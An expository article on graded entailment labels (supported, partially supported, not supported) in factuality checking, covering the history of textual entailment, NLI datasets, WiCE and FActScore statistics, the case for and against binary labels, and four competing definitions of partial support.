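# Supported, partially supported, not supported: graded entailment labels in factuality checking

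## Entailment, claims and the three support labels

Factuality checking means comparing a text with a source to find out whether the source supports what the text asserts. The statement being checked is the claim, and the source text is the evidence. A person or a program compares the two and assigns a label. Researchers run these checks on machine-written summaries, on chatbot answers that cite web pages, and on sentences in Wikipedia. A text is factually consistent with a source when the source supports everything in the text.

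The simplest scheme has two labels, supported and not supported. A three-way scheme adds partially supported, for a claim that the evidence supports only in part. *Towards Fine-Grained Citation Evaluation in Generated Text* (Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. Answering a user's query, a language model wrote that the most humid place in Australia is Macquarie Island, which lies in the Southern Ocean off the coast of Tasmania, and cited a web page. The page supports the part about humidity but not the part about location, so a human assessor marked the citation as partial support. With only two labels, the assessor would have had to either ignore the unsupported location or give the sentence the same label as one that the page doesn't support at all.

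### Entailment

All of these labels rest on a relation called entailment. In linguistics, sentence A entails sentence B if B is true in every possible situation in which A is true. Poliak (2020) points out in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* that computer scientists who work on language use a looser notion. It goes back to the first Recognising Textual Entailment challenge, a competition that the European research network PASCAL ran in 2005. Its organisers, Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini, defined the task in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), where they said that a "text" entails a "hypothesis" if people would typically infer the meaning of the hypothesis from the meaning of the text. The text is the evidence (called the premise in later datasets), and the hypothesis is the claim.

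One of their examples is the sentence "Chrétien visited Peugeot's newly renovated car factory", which entails that Peugeot manufactures cars. Entailment runs in one direction here, since the fact that Peugeot makes cars doesn't imply that Chrétien visited. The inference doesn't have to be certain. Another text in the 2005 data mentions a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. He might have been badly wounded and died the following year, but the annotators labelled the pair True because the context makes a 1993 death very probable. The US standards institute NIST, which ran later rounds, made this tolerance part of the definition. Under its *RTE-5 Main Task Guidelines* (2009), entailment holds if a human who reads the text would infer that the hypothesis is "most likely true".

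Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. Many researchers treat NLI and recognising textual entailment as two names for one task. Some linguists have objected to the word "entailment" in the older name, arguing that the examples also depend on world knowledge and on what a speaker merely implies.

### Two labels and the all-parts rule

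Participants in the first challenge had to label each pair True or False. The organisers' annotation guidelines specified how to label a hypothesis that follows from the text only in part: "Judgment would be False if the hypothesis includes parts that cannot be inferred". Under this all-parts rule, a hypothesis counts as supported only if every part of it is supported. The Macquarie Island sentence is therefore False, and so is a sentence about a subject that the cited page never discusses.

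*The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues, 2007) repeats the rule from the first challenge almost word for word, and NIST kept it in 2009. The rule also shaped the data. For some of the 2007 pairs, which came from news summarisation, annotators made positive examples by taking a partly supported sentence and deleting parts of it until the text fully entailed what remained.

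The organisers also discarded every pair on which annotators disagreed, which removed 19.2% of the 2007 test pairs. Giampiccolo and colleagues attributed the disagreement mostly to hypotheses that were more specific than their texts, for instance because they contained extra information. The Macquarie Island sentence is an example, since it adds an unsupported detail to a supported core. Such sentences were probably less common in the finished test set than in the material it came from.

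### Why neutral does not mean partially supported

A pilot task in 2007 added a third label, though it drew a different distinction. The task asked systems to answer YES, NO or UNKNOWN, to separate hypotheses that the text refutes from those it leaves open. By 2009 the labels were ENTAILMENT, CONTRADICTION and UNKNOWN.

The much larger datasets that followed call the last of these neutral. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) showed crowdworkers the caption of a photograph and asked for three new captions: one definitely true of the photograph, one that might be true, and one definitely false. These became the entailment, neutral and contradiction examples in the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), which has 570,152 sentence pairs. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia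 and Bowman (2017) extended the method to ten genres of written and spoken English. They label a hypothesis neutral if it is neither necessarily true nor necessarily false when the premise is true.

The neutral label therefore applies to the claim as a whole, while partial support depends on how much of the claim the evidence covers. The two can differ when a claim has more than one part. If a claim joins two independent statements with "and", it is true only if both are true and false if either is false, and this rule determines the NLI label in every case. The support labels in the last column follow the wording of *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), where support is partial if a source supports some of the information in a statement but other parts are missing from the source or contradict it.

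| Evidence on one part | Evidence on the other part | Two-way label | NLI label | Support label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| entails it | entails it | entailed | entailment | supported |
| entails it | leaves it open | not entailed | neutral | partially supported |
| entails it | contradicts it | not entailed | contradiction | partially supported |
| leaves it open | leaves it open | not entailed | neutral | not supported |
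| contradicts it | leaves it open or contradicts it | not entailed | contradiction | not supported |

The Macquarie Island sentence belongs in the second row if the cited page has no information about the island's position. Its two-way label is then "not entailed", its NLI label is "neutral" and its support label is "partially supported". Splitting the sentence in two resolves the difficulty, because the page supports the subclaim about humidity but not the one about location.

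Real NLI data contain the same mixture. One SNLI premise is "An older and younger man smiling", with the hypothesis that two men are smiling and laughing at cats playing on the floor. The premise supports the two smiling men and is silent about the cats. Four of five annotators chose neutral and the fifth chose entailment. NIST's guidelines contain a neutral case with no support whatever, in which the text concerns Yahoo's purchase of the company Overture and the hypothesis is that Yahoo manufactures cars. They also have one for the third row. The text describes Jennifer Hawkins as a 21-year-old beauty queen from Australia, the hypothesis makes her 20, and the label is contradiction, although the text bears out everything except her age. A program that has learned the three NLI labels perfectly would still have no way to express what these claims have in common with the Macquarie Island sentence.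 (Not everyone who uses the label "partially supported" would extend it to a contradicted detail.)

The gap does little harm for short sentences. Hypotheses in SNLI average 8.3 tokens (words or punctuation marks), so they seldom have room for a second assertion. The Wikipedia sentences in *WICE* (Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) average 27.4 tokens, and the language model GPT-3.5 split them into an average of 3.0 subclaims each. The subclaim average excludes sentences that yielded only one subclaim or more than six. The researchers remark that a typical NLI dataset would label both partly supported and unsupported claims neutral, which does little to help someone verify a fact.

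### From sentence pairs to summaries, citations and Wikipedia

The organisers of the first challenge had applications in mind. For example, a question-answering system has to find a passage that entails its proposed answer, and a summariser can drop a sentence that the rest of the summary entails. Bowman and colleagues had the more abstract aim of testing how well computer models represent meaning. Factuality checking uses a source document as the premise and a machine-written text as the hypothesis.

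Entailment models were applied early on to checking automatic summaries. Poliak recounts that in 2019 Falke and colleagues asked whether a system trained on SNLI could detect errors in summaries and pick the best of several candidates. They found that the models of the time might not be accurate enough for the ranking. A year later, Barrantes and colleagues reported significantly higher accuracy with newer models trained on a harder NLI dataset.

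Length was one obstacle, because most NLI models had learned from pairs of single sentences. The usual remedy is what Kamoi and colleagues call stretching. The checker cuts the evidence *E* into passages *p*, has the NLI model estimate for each passage the probability that it entails the claim *c*, and keeps the highest value:

score(*c*, *E*) = max over *p* in *E* of P(entailed | *c*, *p*)

Taking the maximum entailment score across passages works well if one passage entails the whole claim. If one passage supports the first half of a long claim and another supports the second half, neither entails the whole claim, so the maximum can stay low even though the document supports the full claim.

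The same task arises with search engines that cite their sources. Liu and colleagues had people audit four services that answer queries in prose with numbered citations: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. Annotators judged, yes or no, whether a sentence's citations together fully supported it. They also rated each individual citation as giving full, partial or no support. Human annotation is slow, so other researchers used NLI models instead. A common choice is AutoAIS, an 11-billion-parameter language model trained on a collection of NLI datasets, which outputs 1 for faithful and 0 for unfaithful. *CiteEval*, a 2025 framework for judging citations, describes NLI with two or three levels of support as still the main method, and criticises it for using only the cited source and leaving out the user's query and the other retrieved documents.

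Kamoi and colleagues built their dataset, WiCE, from Wikipedia claims, which people wrote for readers, and the web articles cited for them. They labelled the claims as supported, partially supported or not supported by those articles.

### Support and truth

Each of these labels describes how a claim relates to a particular piece of evidence, not whether the claim is true. One example in NIST's guidelines pairs a text about the recovery of a space capsule on the 30th anniversary of the first moon landing with the hypothesis that mankind first touched the moon in 1969. Most readers know the hypothesis is true, but the correct label is UNKNOWN because the text does not give the year. Annotators may combine common knowledge with the text, but they may not rely on common knowledge alone.

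The location of Macquarie Island is a similar case. The *Spotlight on* page about the island from Australia's Bureau of Meteorology places it in the Southern Ocean, about half-way between Australia and Antarctica, and *Macquarie Island*, an entry in the conservation union IUCN's survey of World Heritage sites, puts it 1,500 km south-east of Tasmania. "Off the coast of Tasmania", the detail that the cited page fails to support, is therefore a loose description but true, or nearly so. An assessor who knows the geography should still give the same label as one who does not. Likewise, the cited page would support the part of the sentence about humidity even if the page were wrong about it.

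Liu and colleagues make the distinction explicit in their test for full support, which a sentence passes if an ordinary listener would accept it with "According to [the cited pages]" in front. They borrow the term "verifiability" from Wikipedia, where a statement needs a source that fully supports it, and they require a source even for "the Pope is Catholic". A label can also change when evidence is added. In one of their examples, a sentence credits cycling with better cardiovascular health and lower cholesterol, and cites one page for each benefit. Each page alone partially supports the sentence, and the two together fully support it.

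### Five statistics

A few standard statistics measure how well a checker performs or how much human annotators agree. Three of them compare the checker's output with human labels.

- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P (the share of the checker's positive verdicts that are correct) and recall R (the share of the truly positive cases that it finds), or 2PR/(P + R).
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so that 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is a perfect ordering.
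- Pearson correlation measures, from −1 to 1, how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, and to apply it to support labels researchers must first code them as, say, 0, 1 and 2, which places partial support exactly half-way.

The remaining two measure agreement between annotators.

- Cohen's kappa is the agreement between two annotators after a correction for chance, (p − e)/(1 − e), where p is the share of cases on which they agree and e is the share on which they would agree by luck.
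- Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance; it works for any number of annotators and can count a clash between supported and not supported as worse than one between neighbouring labels.

Correcting for chance agreement makes a large difference when there are few labels. Annotators in the 2007 entailment challenge agreed on 87.8% of pairs on average, with an average kappa of 0.75. These figures imply that they would have agreed on about half the pairs by chance.

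## Why a yes/no label loses information on long claims

Under the all-parts rule, the label on a sentence depends on how much the sentence asserts as well as on how accurate it is. Suppose a claim has *n* parts and the evidence supports each part with probability *p*, independently of the others. The claim is supported only if every part is, and the probabilities of independent events multiply:

P(claim supported) = *p* × *p* × … × *p* = *p*ⁿ

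The probability that the evidence supports none of the parts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the probability that it supports only some of them is 1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 0.9, the probabilities are as follows:

| Parts in the claim | All parts supported | Some parts supported | No part supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.00001 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.65 | almost 0 |

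When a claim with one part is labeled "not supported", the evidence supports none of it, but a three-part claim with the same label nearly always has some support, and in nine cases out of ten only one part lacks support.

Passing a sentence only if every statement in it is supported can also reverse a ranking. Suppose 95% of one writer's statements are supported, with five statements per sentence, and 90% of another's are supported, with two per sentence. If errors are independent, 77% of the first writer's sentences will pass, compared with 81% of the second's. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) illustrates the lost information with two machine-written biographies. A reference source supports 66.7% of the facts in one and 10.0% in the other, but both score zero under the strict rule.

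### Support clusters within claims

The subclaims of a real claim aren't independent. For WiCE, a dataset of Wikipedia sentences and their cited web pages, Kamoi and colleagues had annotators label the subclaims and then derived each claim's label from them. A claim is supported if all its subclaims are supported, not supported if all its subclaims are not supported, and partially supported otherwise. The development set has 349 claims and 949 subclaims. The last row of the table shows what we would expect for claims with three subclaims each if the subclaims were independent.

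| | Supported | Partially supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subclaims | 55.8% | 18.2% | 25.9% |
| Claims | 33.0% | 54.7% | 12.3% |
| Claims, if subclaims were independent | 17% | 81% | 2% |

Fully supported claims are about twice as common as they would be if subclaims were supported independently, and wholly unsupported claims are about seven times as common. These predictions assume three subclaims per claim. The development set averages 2.7, which would raise the prediction for full support to about 20%, and variation in the number of subclaims would raise it a little more. But WiCE claims have two to six subclaims each, and no mixture of such claims averaging 2.7 could bring the prediction above 26%. The filtering of the data cannot explain the excess either, because Kamoi and colleagues discarded claims whose subclaims an NLI model had all judged to be entailed, which would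 tend to remove fully supported claims.

The likely reason is that *p* differs from one claim to the next. Some cited pages cover everything in the sentence, and others are mostly about something else. Min and colleagues found a comparable spread in biographies by ChatGPT, where the share of supported facts fell from 80% to 16% as the people described became more obscure. In a sample with equal numbers of three-part claims from those two extremes, 48% of the parts would be supported on average. If every part independently had a 48% chance of support, 11% of the claims would be fully supported. Using the separate rates of 80% and 16% gives 26%, nearly all of it from claims about the well-known people.

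ChatGPT's sentences show the same clustering. They contain 4.4 facts on average, and 58.3% of the facts were supported. If each fact were supported independently of the others, almost 90% of sentences of average length would mix supported and unsupported facts. Min and colleagues found such a mixture in 40%.

The formula *p*ⁿ therefore exaggerates the effect of length, but clustering doesn't remove the effect. If support were perfectly clustered, 55.8% of WiCE claims would be fully supported, the same share as for subclaims, but the real figure is well below that. Longer texts show a similar pattern. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) labelled every sentence in 25 texts from each of four benchmarks. The share of texts that mixed supported and unsupported sentences was 4% in the benchmark with the shortest texts (2.1 sentences on average), 28% at 3.3 sentences, 40% at 3.6 and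 72% at 8.5. The samples are small and the benchmarks differ in genre as well as length, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

### How much the merged label leaves out

Entropy gives one measure of the loss. If the labels occur with shares *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −Σ *q*ᵢ log₂ *q*ᵢ

and it is the average number of bits of information in one label. It would be 0 if every claim had the same label and about 1.58 if three labels were equally common. The three claim labels in WiCE have an entropy of 1.376 bits. Merging "partially supported" with "not supported" leaves shares of 33.0% and 67.0% and an entropy of 0.915 bits, so the merger discards 0.46 bits, a third of the total.

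This figure is an upper limit on the information the third label adds, because entropy also counts annotators' mistakes as information. It also doesn't distinguish long claims from short ones, since the same merger loses 0.43 bits for subclaims. The meaning of the merged label does change with length. Partial support accounts for 41% of the subclaims labeled unsupported in a two-way scheme, and 82% of the claims. A reader told only that a WiCE claim is "not supported" would therefore usually be wrong to conclude that the cited page supports none of it.

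### Checkers' scores on claims and subclaims

Automatic checkers scored lower on whole claims than on subclaims when Kamoi and colleagues tested them on the WiCE dataset in 2023. The test used only two labels, so partial support counted as not supported. One checker, T5-3B, is a language model with three billion parameters that had been trained on another natural language inference dataset but not on WiCE. GPT-4 had an easier task because the researchers gave it the relevant evidence sentences instead of the whole document. They tested it on only 100 claims and 100 subclaims.

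| Checker | F1: claims | F1: subclaims | Accuracy: claims | Accuracy: subclaims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "supported" | 49.6 | 71.6 | 33.0 | 55.8 |
| T5-3B | 64.3 | 83.4 | 75.1 | 79.6 |
| GPT-4 | 61.0 | 91.1 | 77.0 | 92.0 |
| Human | 83.3 | 94.4 | 92.0 | 94.4 |

F1 depends on the share of supported cases, so the gap between the two F1 columns doesn't directly measure how much harder long claims are. A checker that always answers "supported" has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share *q* of supported cases, so its F1 is 2*q*/(1 + *q*). That comes to 49.6 for claims and 71.6 for subclaims, a 22-point difference unrelated to skill. T5-3B's F1 differs by 19 points, so the mix of labels could account for the whole gap.

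Measured by accuracy, however, T5-3B improves less on constant guessing for claims than for subclaims. Always answering "not supported" would be right on about 67% of claims, and T5-3B beats that by only 8 points. On subclaims, it beats the best constant answer by 24 points. GPT-4's results are easier to interpret because it does worse on claims by both F1 and accuracy. Its F1 is 30 points lower on claims than on subclaims, a larger drop than the baseline's 22, and its accuracy is 15 points lower even though a constant answer is right more often on claims. GPT-4 came close to human accuracy on subclaims but fell well short of it on claims.

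Checkers have improved since then. Newer tests on WiCE use balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. A checker that always gives the same answer scores 50%, whatever the mix of labels. In *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024), GPT-4 scored 80.4% on whole WiCE claims. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that by November 2026, the six systems with the highest averages on the wider benchmark scored between 82.7% and 87.1% on WiCE.

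Hobbs and Hinson's own checker did slightly worse, at 81.9%, because it rejected too many supported claims. It splits a claim into parts and accepts the claim only if its parts hold. It rejected 93% of the unsupported WiCE claims but accepted only 71% of the supported ones. One of its component models, given each claim whole, rejected 83% and accepted 88%. AI agents reviewed a sample of the errors and attributed most of the checker's own mistakes to strictness, such as rejecting a claim because a trivial detail was missing. With only two labels, a checker that finds a small gap must either reject the claim or ignore the gap.

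### Two ways to make three labels into two

A benchmark with only two labels has to count partially supported claims as either supported or unsupported. For the 349 WiCE claims, this choice determines whether most are labeled supported. The share is 33.0% if partial support counts as unsupported (the strict rate) and 87.7% if it counts as supported (the lenient rate).

The strict cut separates fully supported claims from all the rest, while the lenient cut separates claims with at least some support in the source from claims with none. In WiCE, the lenient cut discards more information, leaving 0.54 bits compared with 0.915 for the strict cut, because so few claims have no support at all.

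Benchmark designers have mostly set a strict threshold for a yes label. *TRUE* (Honovich et al., 2022) compared 12 automatic measures of factual consistency on 11 existing datasets, after converting every annotation to a yes/no label for the whole text. In one of the datasets, SummEval, annotators rated summaries from 1 to 5. *TRUE* counted a summary as consistent only if all three expert annotators had given it a 5, so a summary with two 5s and a 4 has the same label as one with three 1s. The FRANK dataset has a label for every sentence, and *TRUE* counted a whole summary as inconsistent if any sentence in it was.

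Tang and colleagues made the same choice in LLM-AggreFact, which pools human-labelled claims and is now a standard test for checkers. Five of its ten original datasets (WiCE, REVEAL, FactCheck-GPT, ExpertQA and LFQA) had a label for partial support, which Tang and colleagues mapped to "unsupported". A sixth, ClaimVerify, comes from Liu and colleagues' audit of search engines and already had two labels. Annotators in that audit had finer options when rating individual citations, including one for a source that both supports and refutes a statement.

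For the summaries of scientific papers and government reports in DiverSumm, a benchmark of long summaries, annotators originally recorded the percentage of sentences that were consistent with the source. According to Zhang, Feng and Zhou, the conversion to a yes/no label counts a summary as faithful only if most annotators gave it a perfect score. A long report summary with one inconsistent sentence therefore gets the same label as a fabricated one.

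### The case for binary labels

Honovich and colleagues argued that a yes/no label makes data easier to standardise across tasks and suits the practical job of filtering out unfaithful text. They also argued that text generators were not yet advanced enough for finer distinctions to matter.

The argument for standardising on yes/no labels was strong in 2022. The 11 datasets covered summaries, dialogue, paraphrases and fact verification, with annotations that ranged from rating scales to categories of error, and most had no common scheme finer than yes or no. The argument is weaker now that half of LLM-AggreFact's original datasets distinguish partial support, although their annotators didn't all use the same definition. Researchers can convert three labels to two by grouping partial support with either of the other labels, but they can't recover the third label without annotating the data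 again. The need for a common yes/no score is therefore a good reason to report results in two labels, but not to delete the third from the data.

An editor, human or automatic, could delete the unsupported part of a sentence and keep the rest, and it helps the editor to know that the rest has support. A filter that can only show or withhold the whole sentence has to make a yes/no decision. In some settings, it is also right to require support for every part. Hobbs and Hinson give the example of a clinical study summarised for a regulator, where one wrong dose makes an otherwise accurate document misleading.

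A good yes/no score doesn't guarantee that a checker will filter out unsupported claims well. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, do Rosario and Atef (2026) used 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact to compare OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with jev-1.13.0, a much cheaper model that returns a label and a probability but no text. Their balanced accuracies, averaged over the datasets, were almost equal, at 73.8% and 73.3%, but GPT-6 Astra accepted 28 of the 198 unsupported claims and jev-1.13.0 accepted 46.

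Two labels are enough to see that difference if the two kinds of error are reported separately, so it doesn't by itself show that a third label is necessary. But two labels don't measure how serious the errors were. The 46 claims could be mostly accurate sentences with one missing detail or complete inventions, and a company choosing a filter would want to know which.

The argument that systems are at an early stage is the most outdated. In the datasets that Honovich and colleagues used, between 10.2% and 81.6% of texts were consistent. Hobbs and Hinson cite a leaderboard from the company Vectara that measures how often language models add unsupported content when they summarise a document. In October 2026, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI did so in 6.5% to 19.2% of cases. The tasks and methods differ too much for a precise comparison, but current models usually produce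 a summary that passes as a whole.

As the parts of a claim become more reliable, a claim that fails is more likely to be nearly right. Suppose a claim has five independent parts, each supported with probability *p*. Of the claims that fail the all-parts rule, only 16% have exactly one unsupported part if *p* is 0.5, but 90% do if *p* is 0.95. The contrast would be smaller if unsupported parts clustered, but "not supported" would still become less informative as generators improve. Honovich and colleagues noted a similar pattern in machine translation, where researchers turned to finer annotation only after years of progress had made coarse labels insufficient. Yes/no labels still separate current systems, though. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a hallucination rate of 5.6% on Vectara's leaderboard, lower than any of the four newest models.

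Min and colleagues also object to the third label because the definition of partial support may be subjective and lead annotators to disagree. But two labels still require judgement. Do Rosario and Atef told both of their checkers to reject a claim if the evidence omitted or contradicted any "materially important part" of it, which leaves the checker to decide what is important.

Min and colleagues address this by applying yes/no labels to atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. This recovers much of what a yes/no label on a whole text loses, since a biography can then score 66.7% instead of zero. However, the method depends on how well the text is split. WiCE's subclaims come from such a split, and 18.2% were still only partially supported. Annotators marked about a quarter of the tokens in those subclaims as unsupported.

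## What counts as partial support

Researchers use the label "partially supported" in at least four senses. An invented passage about a museum helps to tell them apart:

> The museum opened in 1902. Most of its rooms are heated. A fire closed it in March 2019, and the builders expected to finish the repairs by June.

The table labels four claims against this passage, using a different definition of partial support in each column. Support may be partial because the evidence backs only some parts of the claim (parts) or only a weaker version of it (weaker version), because the claim is correct but leaves out some of the evidence (omission), or because the evidence makes the claim probable but not certain (probability).

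| Claim | Parts | Weaker version | Omission | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The museum opened in 1902 and a Dutch architect designed it. | partially supported | partially supported | – | not supported |
| All of the museum's rooms are heated. | not supported | partially supported | – | not supported |
| The museum opened in 1902. | supported | supported | partially supported | supported |
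| The museum had reopened by the end of 2019. | not supported | not supported | – | partially supported |

The dashes mark claims that the omission definition doesn't cover, because it concerns answers that are correct but incomplete. Every claim in the table is partially supported under at least one definition, but none is under all four. Two benchmarks could therefore report very different rates of partial support for the same texts, even if their annotators interpreted them the same way.

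### Some parts have support and others do not

Liu and colleagues apply the parts definition to search engines, and Kamoi and colleagues apply it to Wikipedia. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) also adopt it in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, which reports on a competition at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). Systems in the competition answered questions from retrieved passages and cited the passages sentence by sentence. Human assessors and the language model GPT-4o then judged how well the first passage cited for a sentence supported it.

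One answer said that Taylor Swift dated John Mayer, who was 11 years older, that the age difference and his reputation as a playboy reportedly strained the relationship, and that Swift felt taken advantage of. The cited passage confirms the relationship, the age gap and the reputation, but does not mention the strain or Swift's feelings. Both the assessor and GPT-4o chose partial support.

The formal version treats a claim as a conjunction of subclaims. Write *h* for the claim (the hypothesis) and *e* for the evidence:

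*h* = *s*₁ ∧ *s*₂ ∧ … ∧ *s*ₙ

Let *k* be the number of subclaims that *e* entails. The claim is supported if *k* = *n*, not supported if *k* = 0, and partially supported if 0 < *k* < *n*. The museum claim about the Dutch architect has *n* = 2 and *k* = 1.

This version requires a yes/no verdict on every subclaim. In WiCE, Kamoi and colleagues also let annotators label a subclaim partially supported, and one such label is enough to make the whole claim partially supported. The annotators had to decide without this rule whether a subclaim was partially supported. For example, an annotator could mark the word "all" as unsupported in the subclaim "all of the museum's rooms are heated" and label the subclaim partially supported. WiCE's subclaim labels can therefore follow the weaker-version definition instead.

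People don't always follow a definition, even when it is clear. Another sentence in the TREC data says Swift became "less naive and more discerning" as she matured, and the cited passage quotes someone calling her "way less naive". GPT-4o chose partial support and the assessor chose no support. GPT-4o was right by the formal rule, since the passage supports "less naive" but not "more discerning".

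### The evidence supports only a weaker version

Claims often go wrong by exaggerating rather than by adding a separate detail. *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) checks 800 claims from peer reviews of machine-learning papers submitted to two conferences against the papers under review. It labels a claim partially supported, a definition that covers exaggeration, if the reviewed paper supports only "a qualified or incomplete version" of it. In one example, a reviewer writes that a method outperforms all baselines (the older methods used for comparison), but the paper shows that it outperforms most of them.

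The word "incomplete" covers the parts definition, so the claim about the Dutch architect also counts as partially supported. The word "qualified" adds claims that overstate how much, how many or how strongly. Formally, a weaker statement *w* follows from both the claim and the evidence, but the claim itself doesn't follow from the evidence. For example, if all of the museum's rooms are heated, then most of them are, and the passage confirms that most are.

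The claim that the museum had reopened fails this test. The passage supports the statement that the builders expected to finish by June, but the claim doesn't imply it, since a museum can reopen without anyone having expected it to. The Peerify wording would still allow a generous annotator to accept "was due to reopen" as a qualified version of "had reopened".

Whether a detail is an overstatement depends on which text is the claim and which is the evidence. *Why do you say they are similar?* (Lopez-Gazpio, Maritxalar and colleagues, 2016) includes a pair of headlines, one reporting a "bus accident in Pakistan" and the other a "road accident in NW Pakistan". If the first is the claim and the second is the evidence, "bus" is too specific, because the evidence supports only a road accident. "In Pakistan" is less specific than the evidence, so it has full support. If the headlines swap roles,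 "road accident" has full support and "NW" is the overstatement. Annotators recorded which phrase in each pair was more specific and scored both pairs of phrases 4 out of 5 for similarity. The similarity score is the same whichever headline is the claim, so it can't replace a support label.

Overstated causation can fall under either definition. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), whose *CoVer* system checks social media posts against conflicting evidence, discuss a post claiming that a study links COVID-19 vaccines to a rise in excess deaths. Evidence may support the rise but refute the vaccines' role in it. If a checker treats the causal link as a separate subclaim, one part of the claim is supported and the other is not. If the checker keeps the sentence whole, the evidence supports a weaker statement that leaves out the cause.

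The weaker-version definition sets no limit on how weak the supported statement may be. Under it, a passage that mentions one heated room would partially support the claim that all the rooms are heated, and so would a passage in which every room but one has a radiator. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues' own data show how much the label depends on what annotators look at. Of the 800 claims, 310 were partially supported when the labels came from the authors' replies to the reviewers, but only 93 were when the labels came from the papers themselves. An author's reply can explicitly concede half of a criticism, which a paper written before the review can't do.

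### The answer is correct but incomplete

An answer can also count as only partially supported if everything it says is correct but it omits content from the reference answer. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) uses this definition to test LLM judges, which are language models prompted to assign labels. Each judge receives a question, a reference answer and the candidate answer to be labeled.

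Zhang built the labels mechanically from existing question-answering datasets. For questions with a list of correct answers, the fully supported candidate copies the reference word for word, and the partially supported one gives only the first half of the list. Under the parts definition, the shorter list would be fully supported, because the reference supports every item in it.

The omission definition in effect reverses the roles of claim and evidence. Let *A* be the set of statements in the answer and *R* the set of statements in the reference. Two different fractions describe how they match:

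support = (number of statements in *A* that *R* entails) / (number of statements in *A*)

coverage = (number of statements in *R* that *A* entails) / (number of statements in *R*)

The parts definition depends on support, which is the fraction of the claim's parts that the passage supports. The omission definition depends on coverage, which is the fraction of the passage's statements that the claim includes. If the museum passage contains four statements, the claim that the museum opened in 1902 has a support of 1 and a coverage of ¼. Zhang calls support "factual precision" and coverage "strict reference completeness", and the experiments show that a judge can be good at checking one and poor at checking the other.

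In *SemEval-2013 Task 7*, Dzikovska, Nielsen and colleagues (2013) ran a competition in grading students' short answers. The label "partially correct incomplete" meant that an answer contained some but not all of the information in the reference answer. They treated the student's answer as the evidence and the reference answer as the hypothesis, so a correct answer was one that entailed the reference.

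This worked only after Dzikovska and colleagues counted the question as part of the evidence along with the student's answer, because students often skip details that the question has already given them. One question asks how to tell which of two minerals, one brown and one black, is harder. The reference answer is that the harder mineral scratches the other, and that the brown one will have a scratch if the black one is harder. A student wrote only that the harder one will leave a scratch on the other. Even with the question included, some answers that teachers had marked correct did not strictly entail the reference.

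Requiring completeness is sensible when the reference contains exactly what a good answer should contain, but not for summaries, which are supposed to omit most of their source, or for a Wikipedia sentence that cites a long article. Even for answers to questions, readers may be less strict about completeness. Zhang's hand labels for 60 cases were looser than the mechanical ones. An omission is better recorded as a separate fault than as a lack of support, since the source may back everything the text asserts.

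### The evidence makes the claim probable

The last definition concerns how strongly the evidence supports the claim as a whole. The builders' expectation makes it likely that the museum had reopened by the end of 2019, but repairs can overrun. The whole claim is therefore probable, rather than certain in one part and unsupported in another.

In *Uncertain Natural Language Inference*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2020) replaced the three NLI labels with a probability. They showed people sentence pairs from SNLI, the dataset of photograph captions, and asked how likely the hypothesis was to be true given the premise. Pairs with the same original label could receive quite different probabilities. *Ordinal Common-sense Inference*, by Sheng Zhang and colleagues (2017), had earlier used a five-step scale: very likely, likely, plausible, technically possible and impossible.

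Probability and the share of supported parts can come apart in both directions. Suppose a claim has ten parts, and the evidence entails nine of them but gives the tenth a probability of only 0.05. Nine tenths of the claim has support, yet the probability of the whole claim is 0.05. The claim that the museum had reopened might have a probability of 0.9, although the evidence entails none of it. In general, a conjunction is never more probable than its least probable part:

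P(*h* | *e*) ≤ P(*s*ᵢ | *e*) for every subclaim *s*ᵢ

Adding a doubtful detail to a long, accurate sentence can therefore reduce the probability that the whole sentence is true to nearly zero, while hardly changing the share of its content that is supported. Scoring whole claims by probability would have the same defect as the all-parts rule.

Turning probabilities into three support labels would require two cut-offs. The ordinary definition of textual entailment loosely sets the upper one, between supported and partially supported, because the hypothesis only has to be "most likely true". A claim that is probable enough is fully supported, and one just short of that counts as neutral in NLI. Kamoi et al., Liu et al., Thakur et al. and Daghighfarsoodeh et al. all define the middle label by how much of the claim has support, not by how probable the claim is, so an entailment probability of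 0.5 doesn't mean that half the claim has support.

### Facets and partial textual entailment

The idea of judging entailment part by part came from work on computer tutors. Nielsen and Ward (2007), in *A Corpus of Fine-Grained Entailment Relations*, argued that a tutor who knows only that a pupil's answer is wrong can't tell what to ask next. They collected nearly 16,000 answers to science questions from pupils in grades 3 to 6. To compare these with reference answers, they split each reference answer into facets, based roughly on the grammatical structure of the sentence. A facet is usually a pair of related words and the relation between them.

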